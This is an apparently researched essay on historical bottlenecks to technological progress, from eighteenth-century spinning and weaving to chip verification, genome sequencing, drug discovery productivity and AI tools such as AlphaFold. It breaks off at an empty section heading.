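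Edward Baines wrote in 1835 that the lack of yarn was the great impediment to the industry's growth (*Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning 1835*). Each wheel spun only one thread, so thousands of people spinning in their cottages from morning till night could not keep up with the weavers or the merchants' orders. The limit was the labour of spinners using a very slow machine, and growing demand for cloth made the shortage worse.

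The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in 1764, let one worker spin eight or more threads at once, according to Lumen Learning's *Technological Developments in Textiles*. If each thread took as long to spin as on a wheel, one person could now supply a handloom weaver. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule followed in 1779. World History Encyclopedia reports that it eventually had up to 1,320 spindles with three workers, or 440 per worker. Mechanised carding, which prepares fibres for spinning, saved far more labour than Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, the water frame.

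Thirty-one years passed between Kay's patent on the flying shuttle and the jenny. The severe yarn shortage may have been shorter, because opposition from workers who feared for their jobs probably slowed the shuttle's spread. The opposition was so strong that Kay left for Paris.

Once factories were spinning cheap yarn in the 1780s, weaving became the slow stage. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018) describes how the handloom trade expanded and weavers' earnings rose during the 1790s. American scientists' pay rose similarly when the government spent more on research. Raw cotton was evidently not the main limit while yarn was plentiful and cheap, though it became one during the cotton shortage of the 1860s.

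Allen argues that the high earnings encouraged firms to develop the power loom, because each hour of labour it saved was now worth more. Even a fairly inefficient loom could be profitable, so developers did not have to wait for a better and more expensive design. Allen gives prices a larger role than Rosenberg did. An imbalance may attract inventors partly because it makes the scarce labour more expensive.

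Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in 1785, but *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, describes the machine as still in its infancy in 1813. Power looms became competitive only in the 1820s. World History Encyclopedia's *Power Looms in a Textile Mill* puts the number in Britain at 50,000 by 1835. For about forty years, the industry mostly dealt with the shortage of weaving by using more handloom weavers, because power looms were not yet good enough to replace them.

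Human skill continued to matter after power looms replaced handlooms. The economist James Bessen found that an American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one making comparable cloth in 1802. The later weaver ran seven or eight power looms instead of one handloom, so each power loom produced only about three times as much as a handloom had. Bessen attributes much of the shift towards using less labour to weavers acquiring new knowledge and skills rather than to inventions.

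### The design productivity gap

The textile workers made cloth, so a shortage of them did not directly limit research. But in chip design, one of the clearest feedback loops, the slow human work was part of developing the next generation of chips.

By the mid-1990s, factories could put more transistors on a chip than engineers could easily design. According to *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), chip complexity was growing by about 60 per cent a year and designers' productivity by about 20 per cent. At those rates, a company designing the most complex chips would need a third more engineers every year, or about 18 times as many after a decade. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) cites a 1997 industry warning that gave the rates as 40 and 20 per cent, which would mean nearly five times as many engineers after a decade.

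ITRS's *Design* (2001), the design chapter of the chip industry's technology roadmap, estimates how much each change in design methods had raised productivity. It measures productivity in gates, which are small groups of transistors that each carry out a simple logical operation.

| Year | Change in design methods | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Chip companies do their own automated layout | 5,550 |
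| 1995 | One engineer takes a block of circuitry through every stage | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Closely integrated design tools | 91,000 |

Chip design productivity rose almost 23-fold. Copying working blocks into new chips multiplied it by about six, and the other changes together multiplied it by just under four. Reuse left engineers with less to design, but it didn't speed up the design work that remained.

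ITRS estimates that a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the changes since 1993. Companies might not have paid that much, and many would probably have settled for a simpler chip. The productivity figures are also uncertain. A Japanese working group estimated that designers in 1999 were six to twelve times as productive as the table implies.

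Foster concluded that the industry never felt the effects of the gap. On the ITRS figures, however, productivity grew by about 33 per cent a year, faster than the warnings assumed but slower than chip complexity. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (Kahng, Lee and Li, 2016) reports that, from 2007, leading processors fitted about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area with each new manufacturing process, although the processes allowed twice as many. After three steps, a chip would have about half the density that the factory could achieve. Progress continued despite the gap, but companies seem to have left some of their manufacturing capability unused.

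Kahng and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to Yudkowsky's imagined test of giving Intel older computers. They laid out the same three small circuits with versions of one design program released between 2010 and 2015. With a fairly old manufacturing process, layouts from the 2010 version used on average 13 per cent more wire and 9 per cent more power than those from the 2015 version. With a newer process, the two oldest versions could not produce a usable layout of the circuit tested and left more than 5,000 design-rule violations.

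Five years of software improvements therefore brought only modest gains on an old process but were essential for using a newer one. The tests were small, and they kept the computers the same, so they do not show how much the design of later chips benefited from faster ones.

### Verification becomes the largest task

Before a factory makes a chip, engineers have to verify that the design will do what they intended. By 2001, according to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), verification had become the dominant cost of chip design, and verification engineers outnumbered designers by two or three to one on the most complex chips. Companies had automated much of the other work, "leaving verification as the bottleneck".

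Verification also became harder as chips grew. A chip stores bits in small circuits called latches. Each added latch doubles the number of possible states, so ten latches can be in 1,024 states and twenty can be in about a million. Checking every state of a circuit with ten more latches would therefore take the same computer about a thousand times as long. Engineers instead test selected cases, or use formal verification to prove mathematically that a design has a particular property.

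ITRS warned that verification would become a "show-stopping barrier" without major breakthroughs, but it did not become one. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) tracks first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured chip needs no correction before production. It reports that this share has been fairly stable for most of the past twenty years. Engineers planned their tests better, made more use of formal verification, and used emulators, special hardware that runs a design much faster than ordinary simulation.

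Companies also hired more engineers. Part 8 of Siemens' 2022 survey found that demand for verification engineers had grown by 6.2 per cent a year since 2007, compared with 2.7 per cent for design engineers. At those rates, the number of verification engineers on an average project would have grown about 2.5-fold over fifteen years, and the number of designers by about half. The two groups were roughly equal in size by 2022, though some processor projects had five verification engineers for every designer.

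Designers spent 49 per cent of their time on verification. On projects with as many verification engineers as designers, about three-quarters of all engineering time therefore went on verification. Yet verification took up 53 per cent of the average project's schedule in 2018, much the same as in 2012, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*. Better methods and a growing number of staff had kept that share from rising.

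### First-attempt success and AI tools in 2026

The latest survey, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), suggests that this balance may be breaking down. It covers 604 engineers and other specialists, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. Verification still took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. Foster reports in Siemens' own summary of the study that only 5 per cent of those working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024.

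Success had already fallen from 31 to 24 per cent over the eight years to 2022, according to SemiWiki's *Transforming Functional Verification through Intelligence*. The steeper fall since then is harder to judge. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so earlier and later figures are not directly comparable. The figures for 2024 and 2026 are more comparable, but 5 per cent of 320 people is only 16. Many participants also worked on processors and AI chips, which are especially complex. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but that alone would not explain a change between two of its own surveys.

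Foster does not attribute the fall to any single cause, such as a shortage of verification engineers. Logic errors are still a major reason chips need corrected versions, but firmware, security, power and timing also cause problems. Parts of a chip that pass their own tests may still fail when they run together with real software.

AI is already common in this work. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 per cent of participants reported using it beyond trials, but only 9 per cent described it as broadly integrated into verification. They used it mainly to find the causes of errors, write tests and analyse which behaviours the tests had covered. The most common benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging. Cost was less of a problem for participants than fitting AI into their existing tools, finding good data and trusting its results.

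Success rates fell while AI use was widespread. But the chips changed too, and results might have been worse without AI, so the decline does not show that the tools failed. The survey also counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so it is a poor guide to what the newest AI agents can do. Still, these figures show no sign that AI had removed the bottleneck by 2026.

Debugging, a promising task for AI, takes up 47 per cent of verification time, according to SemiWiki. If AI did all of it without taking up engineers' time, the same engineers could do almost 1.9 times as much of the remaining work, about the same gain as ten years of hiring at the earlier rate. Larger gains would require automating most of the other work too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* reports a design-tool executive's estimate that AI-based tools could raise productivity about 100-fold.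 By Amdahl's law, though, even instant design would only make projects twice as fast if verification took as long as it does now.

### How long the bottlenecks lasted

The dates are approximate, because a shortage rarely begins or ends in a particular year.

| Slow work | How long it was the main limit | What relieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning by wheel | Up to about 30 years, from 1733 to the 1760s | Spinning machines |
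| Weaving by hand | About 40 years, from the 1780s to the 1820s | More weavers, then power looms |
| Designing and laying out circuits | About 10 years, until around 2001 | Reused blocks and better tools |
| Verifying chips | At least 25 years so far | More engineers and better methods, but only in part |

People did the slow work in all four cases, but a shortage of researchers did not necessarily determine how long it took to replace those workers. Cartwright had built a power loom decades before most weavers had to compete with one. Allen argues that its development depended partly on whether the savings in wages would cover the cost. Bicycle makers could correct their imbalance with a drill from another industry, so they did not have to wait for someone to invent one.

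Chip verification comes closer than spinning to a human bottleneck in research, because engineers have to understand an unfamiliar failure before they can correct it. Adding engineers helped projects keep up, as one would expect if skilled people were scarce, but verification was also getting harder. A chip with twice as many transistors may need far more than twice as much checking, so verification has to keep improving just to keep up with larger chips. By contrast, spinning machines could end the yarn shortage because a yard of cloth needs the same amount of yarn however many yards a mill produces.

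Companies can also reduce how much checking they need. The ITRS recommended preventing errors through stricter design rules instead of searching for them afterwards, and Siemens found in 2022 that projects with little verification typically combined blocks that engineers had already checked. Reusing blocks therefore reduces checking as well as design work. It helps less with failures that arise only when correct blocks interact, and these are becoming more important.

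## Cheap sequencing, mass screening and predicted proteins: what did not speed up in medicine

Cloth and chips kept getting cheaper while their makers dealt with one bottleneck after another. New medicines became far more expensive to develop, even though several research steps became much cheaper, including reading DNA, testing compounds for their effect on disease, and working out the shapes of proteins.

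### The falling cost of a genome

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical units, called bases. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion of them. Since 2001, NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds.

| Date | Cost of sequencing one human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | About $95 million |
| 2006 | About $14 million |
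| Mid-2015 | Just above $4,000 |
| Late 2015 | Under $1,500 |
| May 2022 | About $500 |

The first and last figures come from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which reproduces NHGRI's data, and the others come directly from NHGRI. The official series ends in 2022, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) had no later figures as of July 2026. The cost fell about 190,000-fold in just under 21 years. If it had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have fallen about 1,300-fold. The steepest fall began in January 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines.

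These NHGRI figures include labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing, but not identifying the differences between one person's DNA and another's or interpreting them. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* puts the recent cost of sequencing a genome for research at about $600, or about $200 on one of the newest machines running at full capacity. A complete clinical test, including interpretation, costs about $3,400. If sequencing accounts for $600 of that, making it free would reduce the test's cost by less than a fifth.

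Sequencing is still a substantial cost in some settings. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* analysed the costs of one established method for testing tumours. The main cost was consumables, particularly the flow cells in which the machines read DNA, so cheaper supplies would help hospitals offer that test more widely.

### From reading DNA to understanding it

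Once laboratories could read many genes cheaply, they found far more variants (differences from the usual DNA sequence) than they could explain. When a laboratory cannot tell whether a variant causes disease, it reports a "variant of uncertain significance", which doctors cannot use for diagnosis or treatment.

*Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) examined the results of 1.69 million people whom one company had tested for inherited diseases. Forty-one per cent had at least one uncertain variant, and for 32 per cent uncertain variants were the only finding. The share of people who received a diagnosis stayed below 20 per cent however many genes the laboratory tested, while the share with only uncertain results grew with the number of genes tested.

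During the eight years of the study, the laboratory reclassified only 7.3 per cent of the distinct uncertain variants it had found. Reclassification took an average of 22 months for variants that proved harmful and 31 months for harmless ones. The deciding evidence most often came from patients, such as a sick child with a variant that neither parent had, though laboratory experiments also helped. An expert who read the existing evidence ten times faster would still often have to wait for another patient with the same variant.

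Researchers can now produce some of this evidence in bulk. Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, measured the effects of tens of thousands of variants and added measurements by other laboratories. In one method, they edited human cells to carry different variants of a gene, then sequenced them to see which variants harmed their growth. They combined the measurements with computer predictions and could classify 75 per cent of the 16,115 uncertain variants in 40 genes, with an error rate below 1 per cent. They could also classify 62 per cent of about 90,000 variants that nobody had yet found in a patient.

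Cheap sequencing thus helped to relieve the bottleneck it had exposed, but only after researchers invented new experiments, and those 40 genes are about 1 per cent of the genes that matter in clinical testing. Prediction alone has helped less. *AI in variant analysis* (Wilk, Taluri and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI model that reclassified about 9 per cent of more than 17,000 uncertain variants linked to heart-muscle disease. The two results cover different genes, so they can be compared only roughly. Wilk and colleagues expect AI to save experts much of the work of gathering and ranking evidence, but not to replace the biological evidence.

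New knowledge also has to reach patients. The Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision medicine* found that at least 1.6 per cent of the variant classifications in the health records it examined were out of date. In 26 cases the laboratory had updated a public database but nobody had told the patient. Under current guidance, the patient, doctor, hospital and laboratory share responsibility for this, which one of the researchers said makes it "no one's responsibility" in practice.

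The main remaining limit on genetic diagnosis is missing evidence about what variants do, followed by expert time. Sequencing technology is also still a limit. According to *Genomic Strategies in Pediatric Care*, about 40 to 60 per cent of patients who probably have a single-gene disease get no molecular diagnosis, partly because common sequencing methods miss some kinds of variant.

### Eroom's law

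Drug research became less productive for decades even as its tools became cheaper. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years. In 2012 Jack Scannell and co-authors called this Eroom's law, spelling the "Moore" in Moore's law backwards. Scannell puts the total fall at roughly a hundredfold in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

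The tools improved greatly over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to take at most a thousandth of the labour it had taken fifty years earlier. From the mid-1990s, robotic screening cut the cost of testing collections of compounds against a protein by 90%.

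US regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while companies' spending per drug rose sharply. The number of drugs approved per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then recovered modestly, and regulators have since approved roughly twice as many drugs a year. Part of the recovery reflects a shift to rare diseases, so new drugs now have fewer eligible patients. Counting approvals also gives a vaccine that protects billions of people the same weight as a drug with a marginal benefit.

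More recent figures show little sign of a lasting recovery. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of each novel drug at more than $3.5 billion. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, which follows 20 large companies, reports that the average cost of bringing a drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The return on research recovered to 7.0 per cent, but would have been 2.9 per cent without GLP-1 drugs, a new class of diabetes and weight-loss treatments. Companies have had plenty of candidates. The number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*.

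Money and regulation account for some of the long decline. When a drug's patent expires, cheap copies stay on sale, and a new drug has to be better than those copies to earn much. Copies rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 per cent today. Regulators also demand more evidence than they once did, and doctors can no longer experiment on patients as freely as in the 1950s. Scannell thinks this freedom may have made research extremely productive, though it would horrify people now.

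### Why a slightly worse test can cancel a much larger search

Before a drug reaches patients, researchers test it on isolated proteins, cells or animals. Scannell and Bosley proposed that the quality of these early tests had fallen while their speed rose. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between drug candidates' scores on it and how well they would do in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it gives no information.

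In the model, every compound has a test score Y and a true value in patients R. Both follow a bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between them. Researchers take a compound forward if Y reaches a threshold y, and it works in patients if R reaches a threshold r. The share of chosen compounds that work is then

success rate = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y)

where P means probability. Faster screening allows a stricter threshold, because a company that can test 10,000 compounds instead of 1,000 can take only the best one in 10,000.

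Suppose that one compound in a hundred would work, one of the cases Scannell and Bosley consider. Their formula gives these approximate success rates:

| Correlation with results in patients | Best one in 1,000 | Best one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |

Screening ten times faster with the same test raises the success rate from 23 to 34 per cent. But if the faster test matches the disease slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.4, the rate falls below where it started, to 21 per cent. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 change too small to notice.

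Running several poor tests in a row does not make up for the lack of a good one. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten would work, and researchers apply four tests, each set so that only the top tenth of the original candidates would pass. If the correlations are all 0.9, researchers have to screen 22 candidates to find one that works, and 91 per cent of the drugs that pass all four tests and enter trials are effective. If the correlations are all 0.3, they have to screen about 739 candidates, roughly 34 times as many, and only 48 per cent of the drugs that enter trials are effective.

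Laboratory tests of drugs may have become less predictive because researchers now have less need for the best ones. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure responded to drugs much as people did, so researchers found effective drugs for those conditions. Once those drugs became cheap, there was little reason to look for more. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where laboratory models predict poorly but remain in use because nobody has anything better.

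This is a hypothesis, because researchers can rarely measure a test's predictive validity until many of the drugs it selected have gone through trials. The calculation shows that a small decline in validity would have cancelled large gains in speed, but not that the decline took place. The recovery after 2010 gives the hypothesis some support, because new approvals increased most where genetics had linked a disease to a simple cause, which makes it easier to build a good model and find the right patients. The hypothesis also avoids a circular argument that Scannell and Bosley criticise, in which people infer from falling research productivity that the easy discoveries have run out.

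The main limit in drug discovery was therefore probably poor models of disease, and weak financial incentives helped keep them poor. A company can patent a new molecule, but once a trial proves that a new way of treating a disease works, competitors can use that knowledge without paying for the model behind it. Human thinking was a less direct limit. Scannell sees no shortage of proposed treatments, but more or better scientists could speed up the invention of better disease models, though they would still have to check those models against results in patients.

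### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, making AlphaFold the clearest case of AI almost completely taking over a slow scientific task.

A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2's predictions submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. A predicted shape helps researchers interpret X-ray data, so AlphaFold can complement experiments as well as replace them. The more productive laboratories may also have adopted it sooner, in which case the true effect is smaller.

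The predictions can also help researchers find molecules that bind to a protein. Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, searched large collections of molecules by computer for ones that would fit two proteins found in the brain, then tested hundreds of the selected molecules in the laboratory. AlphaFold's predicted shapes led to about as many successful molecules as shapes from experiments did.

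A molecule that binds to a protein may still do nothing for the disease, and researchers cannot tell from the protein's shape whether blocking it will help patients. Finding the shape was also seldom the longest part of a project. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and AlphaFold saves one year, development becomes only 1.09 times as fast. Scannell wrote that the areas where AI in general had made the most progress were rarely the ones that set the pace of drug research. AlphaFold removed a limit in structural biology, but limited knowledge of disease and the time trials take still held back new medicines.

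### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drugs go through three main phases of testing in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2 the success rate was about 40 per cent, similar to that of other drugs. The phase 2 sample was very small, but we would expect this pattern from Scannell and Bosley's argument if AI had improved the molecules more than the understanding of disease.

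Individual drugs have had mixed results:

| Drug and disease | Role of computers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Physics simulations and machine learning helped design the molecule | Succeeded in two phase 3 trials, reported in December 2025 |
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | AI chose the target and designed the molecule | Promising phase 2a trial, published in June 2025 |
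| REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain | AI identified an existing compound as a possible treatment | Stopped in May 2025 after longer phase 2 data did not confirm early signs of benefit |

Zasocitinib's success is weak evidence that AI has solved choosing drug targets. The drug blocks a protein called TYK2, and in 2022 US regulators had already approved another psoriasis drug that acts on the same protein. Researchers therefore knew that targeting TYK2 worked in patients. The remaining task was to design a better molecule, which is the kind of problem faster chemistry should help with most.

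Rentosertib is a better test because its target was new. In the trial, 71 patients in China took the drug on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo, for twelve weeks. Those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the average fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than twenty people and the trial mainly tested safety, so only a larger trial can establish the benefit.

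Insilico Medicine, the drug's developer, took about eighteen months to get from choosing the target to a molecule ready for further safety tests. More than three years passed between the start of phase 1 and publication of the phase 2a results, and phase 3 is still to come. For a drug that AI can design this quickly, the largest remaining obstacle is the time trials take, followed by their cost.

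### Whether better prediction could shorten the trials

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that clinical trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work. If so, AI that found more effective drugs would also shorten trials, and trial length would not be a fixed limit on the overall speedup, as it would be under Amdahl's law.

The statistics support this. For a standard comparison of two groups, a common rule is

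patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the usual spread of results between patients. With d at 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients. With d at 0.8, it needs only 25. The same gain is possible without a better drug. If a quarter of patients benefit by 0.8 and the rest not at all, the average effect is 0.2 and the trial needs 400 patients per group. If a genetic test could pick out the quarter who benefit, it would need 25. Cheap sequencing could thus shorten trials once researchers knew which variants mattered.

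The COVID-19 vaccines show how fast trials can go. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Its main trial had about 43,000 participants, and of the first 170 who fell ill, 162 had received the placebo. The trial produced a result within months because the vaccine was highly effective and the disease was common. Money and regulation also accounted for part of the speed, since governments had ordered doses in advance and regulators reviewed data as they arrived.

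Most diseases do not allow such a quick answer. A drug meant to prevent dementia may need years to show a benefit, however large, unless an early sign such as a blood test result reliably predicts the outcome. Trials also have to be large enough to detect rare harms. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Better prediction could tell them which harms to look for, but regulators would need good reason to accept predictions in place of data from patients.

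Better prediction can save time even if individual trials take as long as they do now. Failed projects account for most of the cost of drug research. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, companies would need half as many phase 2 trials for each drug that passed.

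## Were skilled people the limit, or capital, materials, demand and harder problems?

Medicines became more expensive to develop for several reasons at once, and we can't tell from the total cost how much each one mattered. Any explanation of why older technologies did not keep accelerating has the same problem. Economists and historians have tried to separate the causes by studying events that suddenly changed one input, such as a war that cut off a raw material, while the others stayed roughly the same.

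### Departments that lost scientists and departments that lost buildings

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities in Germany in 1933 and in Austria in 1938. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the dismissals and the bombing to compare the value of people and buildings to physics, chemistry and mathematics departments. Some departments lost nobody and others lost much of their staff, for reasons that had little to do with whether a department was improving or declining. Bombers could seldom aim well enough to target a particular department.

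A department that lost 10 per cent of its scientists soon produced 0.2 standard deviations less research, compared with 0.05 less for one that lost 10 per cent of its buildings. A standard deviation measures how much output typically varied.

This fourfold difference is weaker evidence of a shortage of people than it seems. A department that divides its budget well would get about as much extra research from spending slightly more on salaries as from spending the same amount on buildings and equipment, so losing 10 per cent of either does damage in proportion to its share of the budget. If salaries took four-fifths of the budget, losing 10 per cent of the scientists would do four times as much harm as losing 10 per cent of the buildings and equipment, even if scientists were no scarcer.

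The duration of the losses is more informative. Bombed departments recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. A government with enough money could rebuild a laboratory in a few years but could not replace leading scientists so easily, and Waldinger found losing them especially harmful.

The dismissed scientists included many of the best in their fields, so losing 10 per cent of the staff could mean losing more than 10 per cent of a department's ability. Many continued their work in Britain or the United States, so science as a whole lost less than their old departments did. Mathematicians can work in a damaged building, and even physicists needed less equipment then than they do now. A similar comparison for modern particle physics might give a very different ratio.

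### Mechanical skill, wages and coal

Historians disagree about whether Britain industrialised first because its workers were skilled or because their wages were high. Robert Allen, who linked the power loom to weavers' high earnings, argues more broadly that British wages were high and coal was cheap by international standards, so machines that replaced labour with energy paid for themselves in Britain before they did elsewhere. On this view, other countries had capable inventors but less reason to build the machines.

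In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda argue that skill mattered more. They compared the 41 counties of England to see which conditions predicted the share of men working in textiles in 1831. The supply of mechanics and toolmakers, farm labourers' wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70 per cent of the variation. A county with 10 per cent more of its men in these skilled trades had a textile share about 21 per cent higher, while one with 10 per cent higher wages had a share about 44 per cent lower.

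Being close to coal made no clear difference to textiles, since early mills needed little power and often got it from water. The number of local banks did not predict textile employment either, which counts somewhat against capital as the limit. In metalworking, however, nearness to coal and a long tradition of metalwork in the West Midlands predicted employment, while the supply of mechanics did not. Kelly and colleagues reported the same main conclusion about skill and low wages in the version they published in 2023.

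Nobody counted mechanics in the 1760s, so Kelly and colleagues estimated the supply from men over sixty in the 1851 census, most of whom had begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. By then, spinning machines had been in use for decades, so the mills might have attracted or trained the mechanics. To check this, they used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which should have been lower where many masters competed for apprentices. The estimated effect of skill remained large but became much less precise. The fee records also come from a London guild, and about 80 per cent of watchmakers in Lancashire, the main watchmaking region, never trained through it.

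Kelly and colleagues think their wage result helps refute the theory that high wages caused the Industrial Revolution. But a mill owner with a labour-saving machine still has a reason to put it where labour is cheap. High wages could therefore have encouraged people to invent the machines, even if mill owners then installed them in the parts of England where wages were low. Allen's argument is also about differences between countries, which a study of English counties cannot test directly.

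Their comparison with France is a better reply to Allen. They say that, adjusted for the higher productivity of English workers, unskilled labour was no cheaper in France, while highly skilled labour was considerably cheaper in England, so English artisans moved to France for better pay. If these figures are right, Britain's advantage came more from a plentiful supply of people who could build and maintain machines than from a general shortage of cheap labour.

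Few of these skilled people were scientists. When a partner asked James Watt what mainly hindered building steam engines, he answered that it was "always smith-work". Watt's firm coped with a shortage of good craftsmen by standardising engine sizes and dividing the work into narrower jobs. Because England's guilds were weak, growing trades could also take on apprentices quickly. By the 1820s, demand for textile machinery had made Manchester the world centre for developing machine tools, and the work trained more mechanics. Skilled people were scarce at any given time, but over several decades the industry helped to produce more of them.

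### Why nobody finished Babbage's engine

The Difference Engine is a useful case because people have blamed its failure on precision, money, management and demand. Charles Babbage designed it to calculate and print mathematical tables. Navigators and astronomers relied on such tables, which often contained errors. The British government began paying for the engine in 1823. In 1832 Joseph Clement, a leading London toolmaker, completed a working section that was about one-seventh of the calculating mechanism. He stopped work the next year in a dispute with Babbage over payment and the move to a new workshop. The government formally gave up in 1842 after spending about £17,000.

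Workshops of Babbage's time could probably make parts accurately enough for a working engine, although a popular explanation for his failure was that they could not. The Science Museum in London tested this by building Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine he designed in the late 1840s. Surviving parts from Clement's workshop matched one another to within about two thousandths of an inch, and the museum's builders aimed for no better accuracy than Babbage could have obtained. They finished the calculating section in 1991, and it worked.

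The museum's success shows that precision was not an absolute barrier, but not that Babbage could have afforded the machine. The museum's builders made thousands of nearly identical parts with modern machine tools, while Clement's craftsmen had to do much of this work by hand. The first engine also needed about 25,000 parts, around three times as many as the later design. Skilled labour may therefore have limited the project because it was expensive, even though the craftsmen were good enough.

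A simple lack of money is a less plausible explanation, because £17,000 would have bought more than twenty steam locomotives in the early 1830s. Management was clearly poor. Babbage and Clement could not agree on terms, and by 1834 Babbage was designing a more ambitious machine, the Analytical Engine, while the first was still unfinished.

Demand was also weak. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, told the government in 1842 that the engine was "worthless". Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, completed a difference engine with a less exacting design in 1853. They sold it to an observatory in the United States, and the British government bought a second one, but they found few other customers. Weak demand better explains why the Scheutz machines did not lead to a series of improved ones, although poor management probably explains why Babbage's first engine remained unfinished.

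The money did improve some people's skills. Joseph Whitworth, who later introduced standard screw threads and greatly improved precision measurement, had worked for Clement.

### A shortage of cotton

Before the American Civil War, the United States supplied 77 per cent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 per cent. The war began in April 1861, and a naval blockade cut off most of the American supply. British cotton production fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked shorter hours. Raw cotton was the tightest limit on cloth production in those years, since the mills, machines and workers were still there.

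India was the main alternative, but its cotton was dirty and had shorter fibres, and its small seeds were hard to remove without cutting the fibres. Mills needed better machines to remove seeds, open the compressed cotton and clean it. In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) used British patents to test whether inventors responded. Before the war, these three kinds of machine accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of patents in 22 preparation and spinning technologies. Their share rose above 15 per cent during the war and fell back to 6 per cent by 1867. Patents for the three roughly tripled relative to patents for the other 19 technologies.

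The inventions seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills at first lost about 22 per cent of the weight of Indian cotton as waste, and just under 10 per cent of other cotton. By 1866–1868, waste from Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton, which had dropped as Indian supplies increased, also recovered from late 1862. Relative prices for Brazilian and Egyptian cotton stayed low. Those supplies had grown too, but they were too small to attract much invention.

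With only three affected technologies, the patent result only just passes Hanlon's most cautious statistical test. The waste estimate also assumes that Indian cotton caused the whole increase in waste between 1860 and 1862. Still, the patents, prices and waste all changed in the expected direction.

The speed of the response suggests that a lack of skilled people had not held back better machines for Indian cotton. Dobson & Barlow, a large maker of textile machinery, had not produced machines for removing cotton seeds before the war, but went through four designs in about four years. Britain could not have trained a new generation of engineers in that time. Its existing engineers already had the ability, and the cotton shortage gave them a reason to use it on this problem. The shortage limited cloth production but sped up progress in one part of the technology for making cloth.

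### Larger markets for medicines

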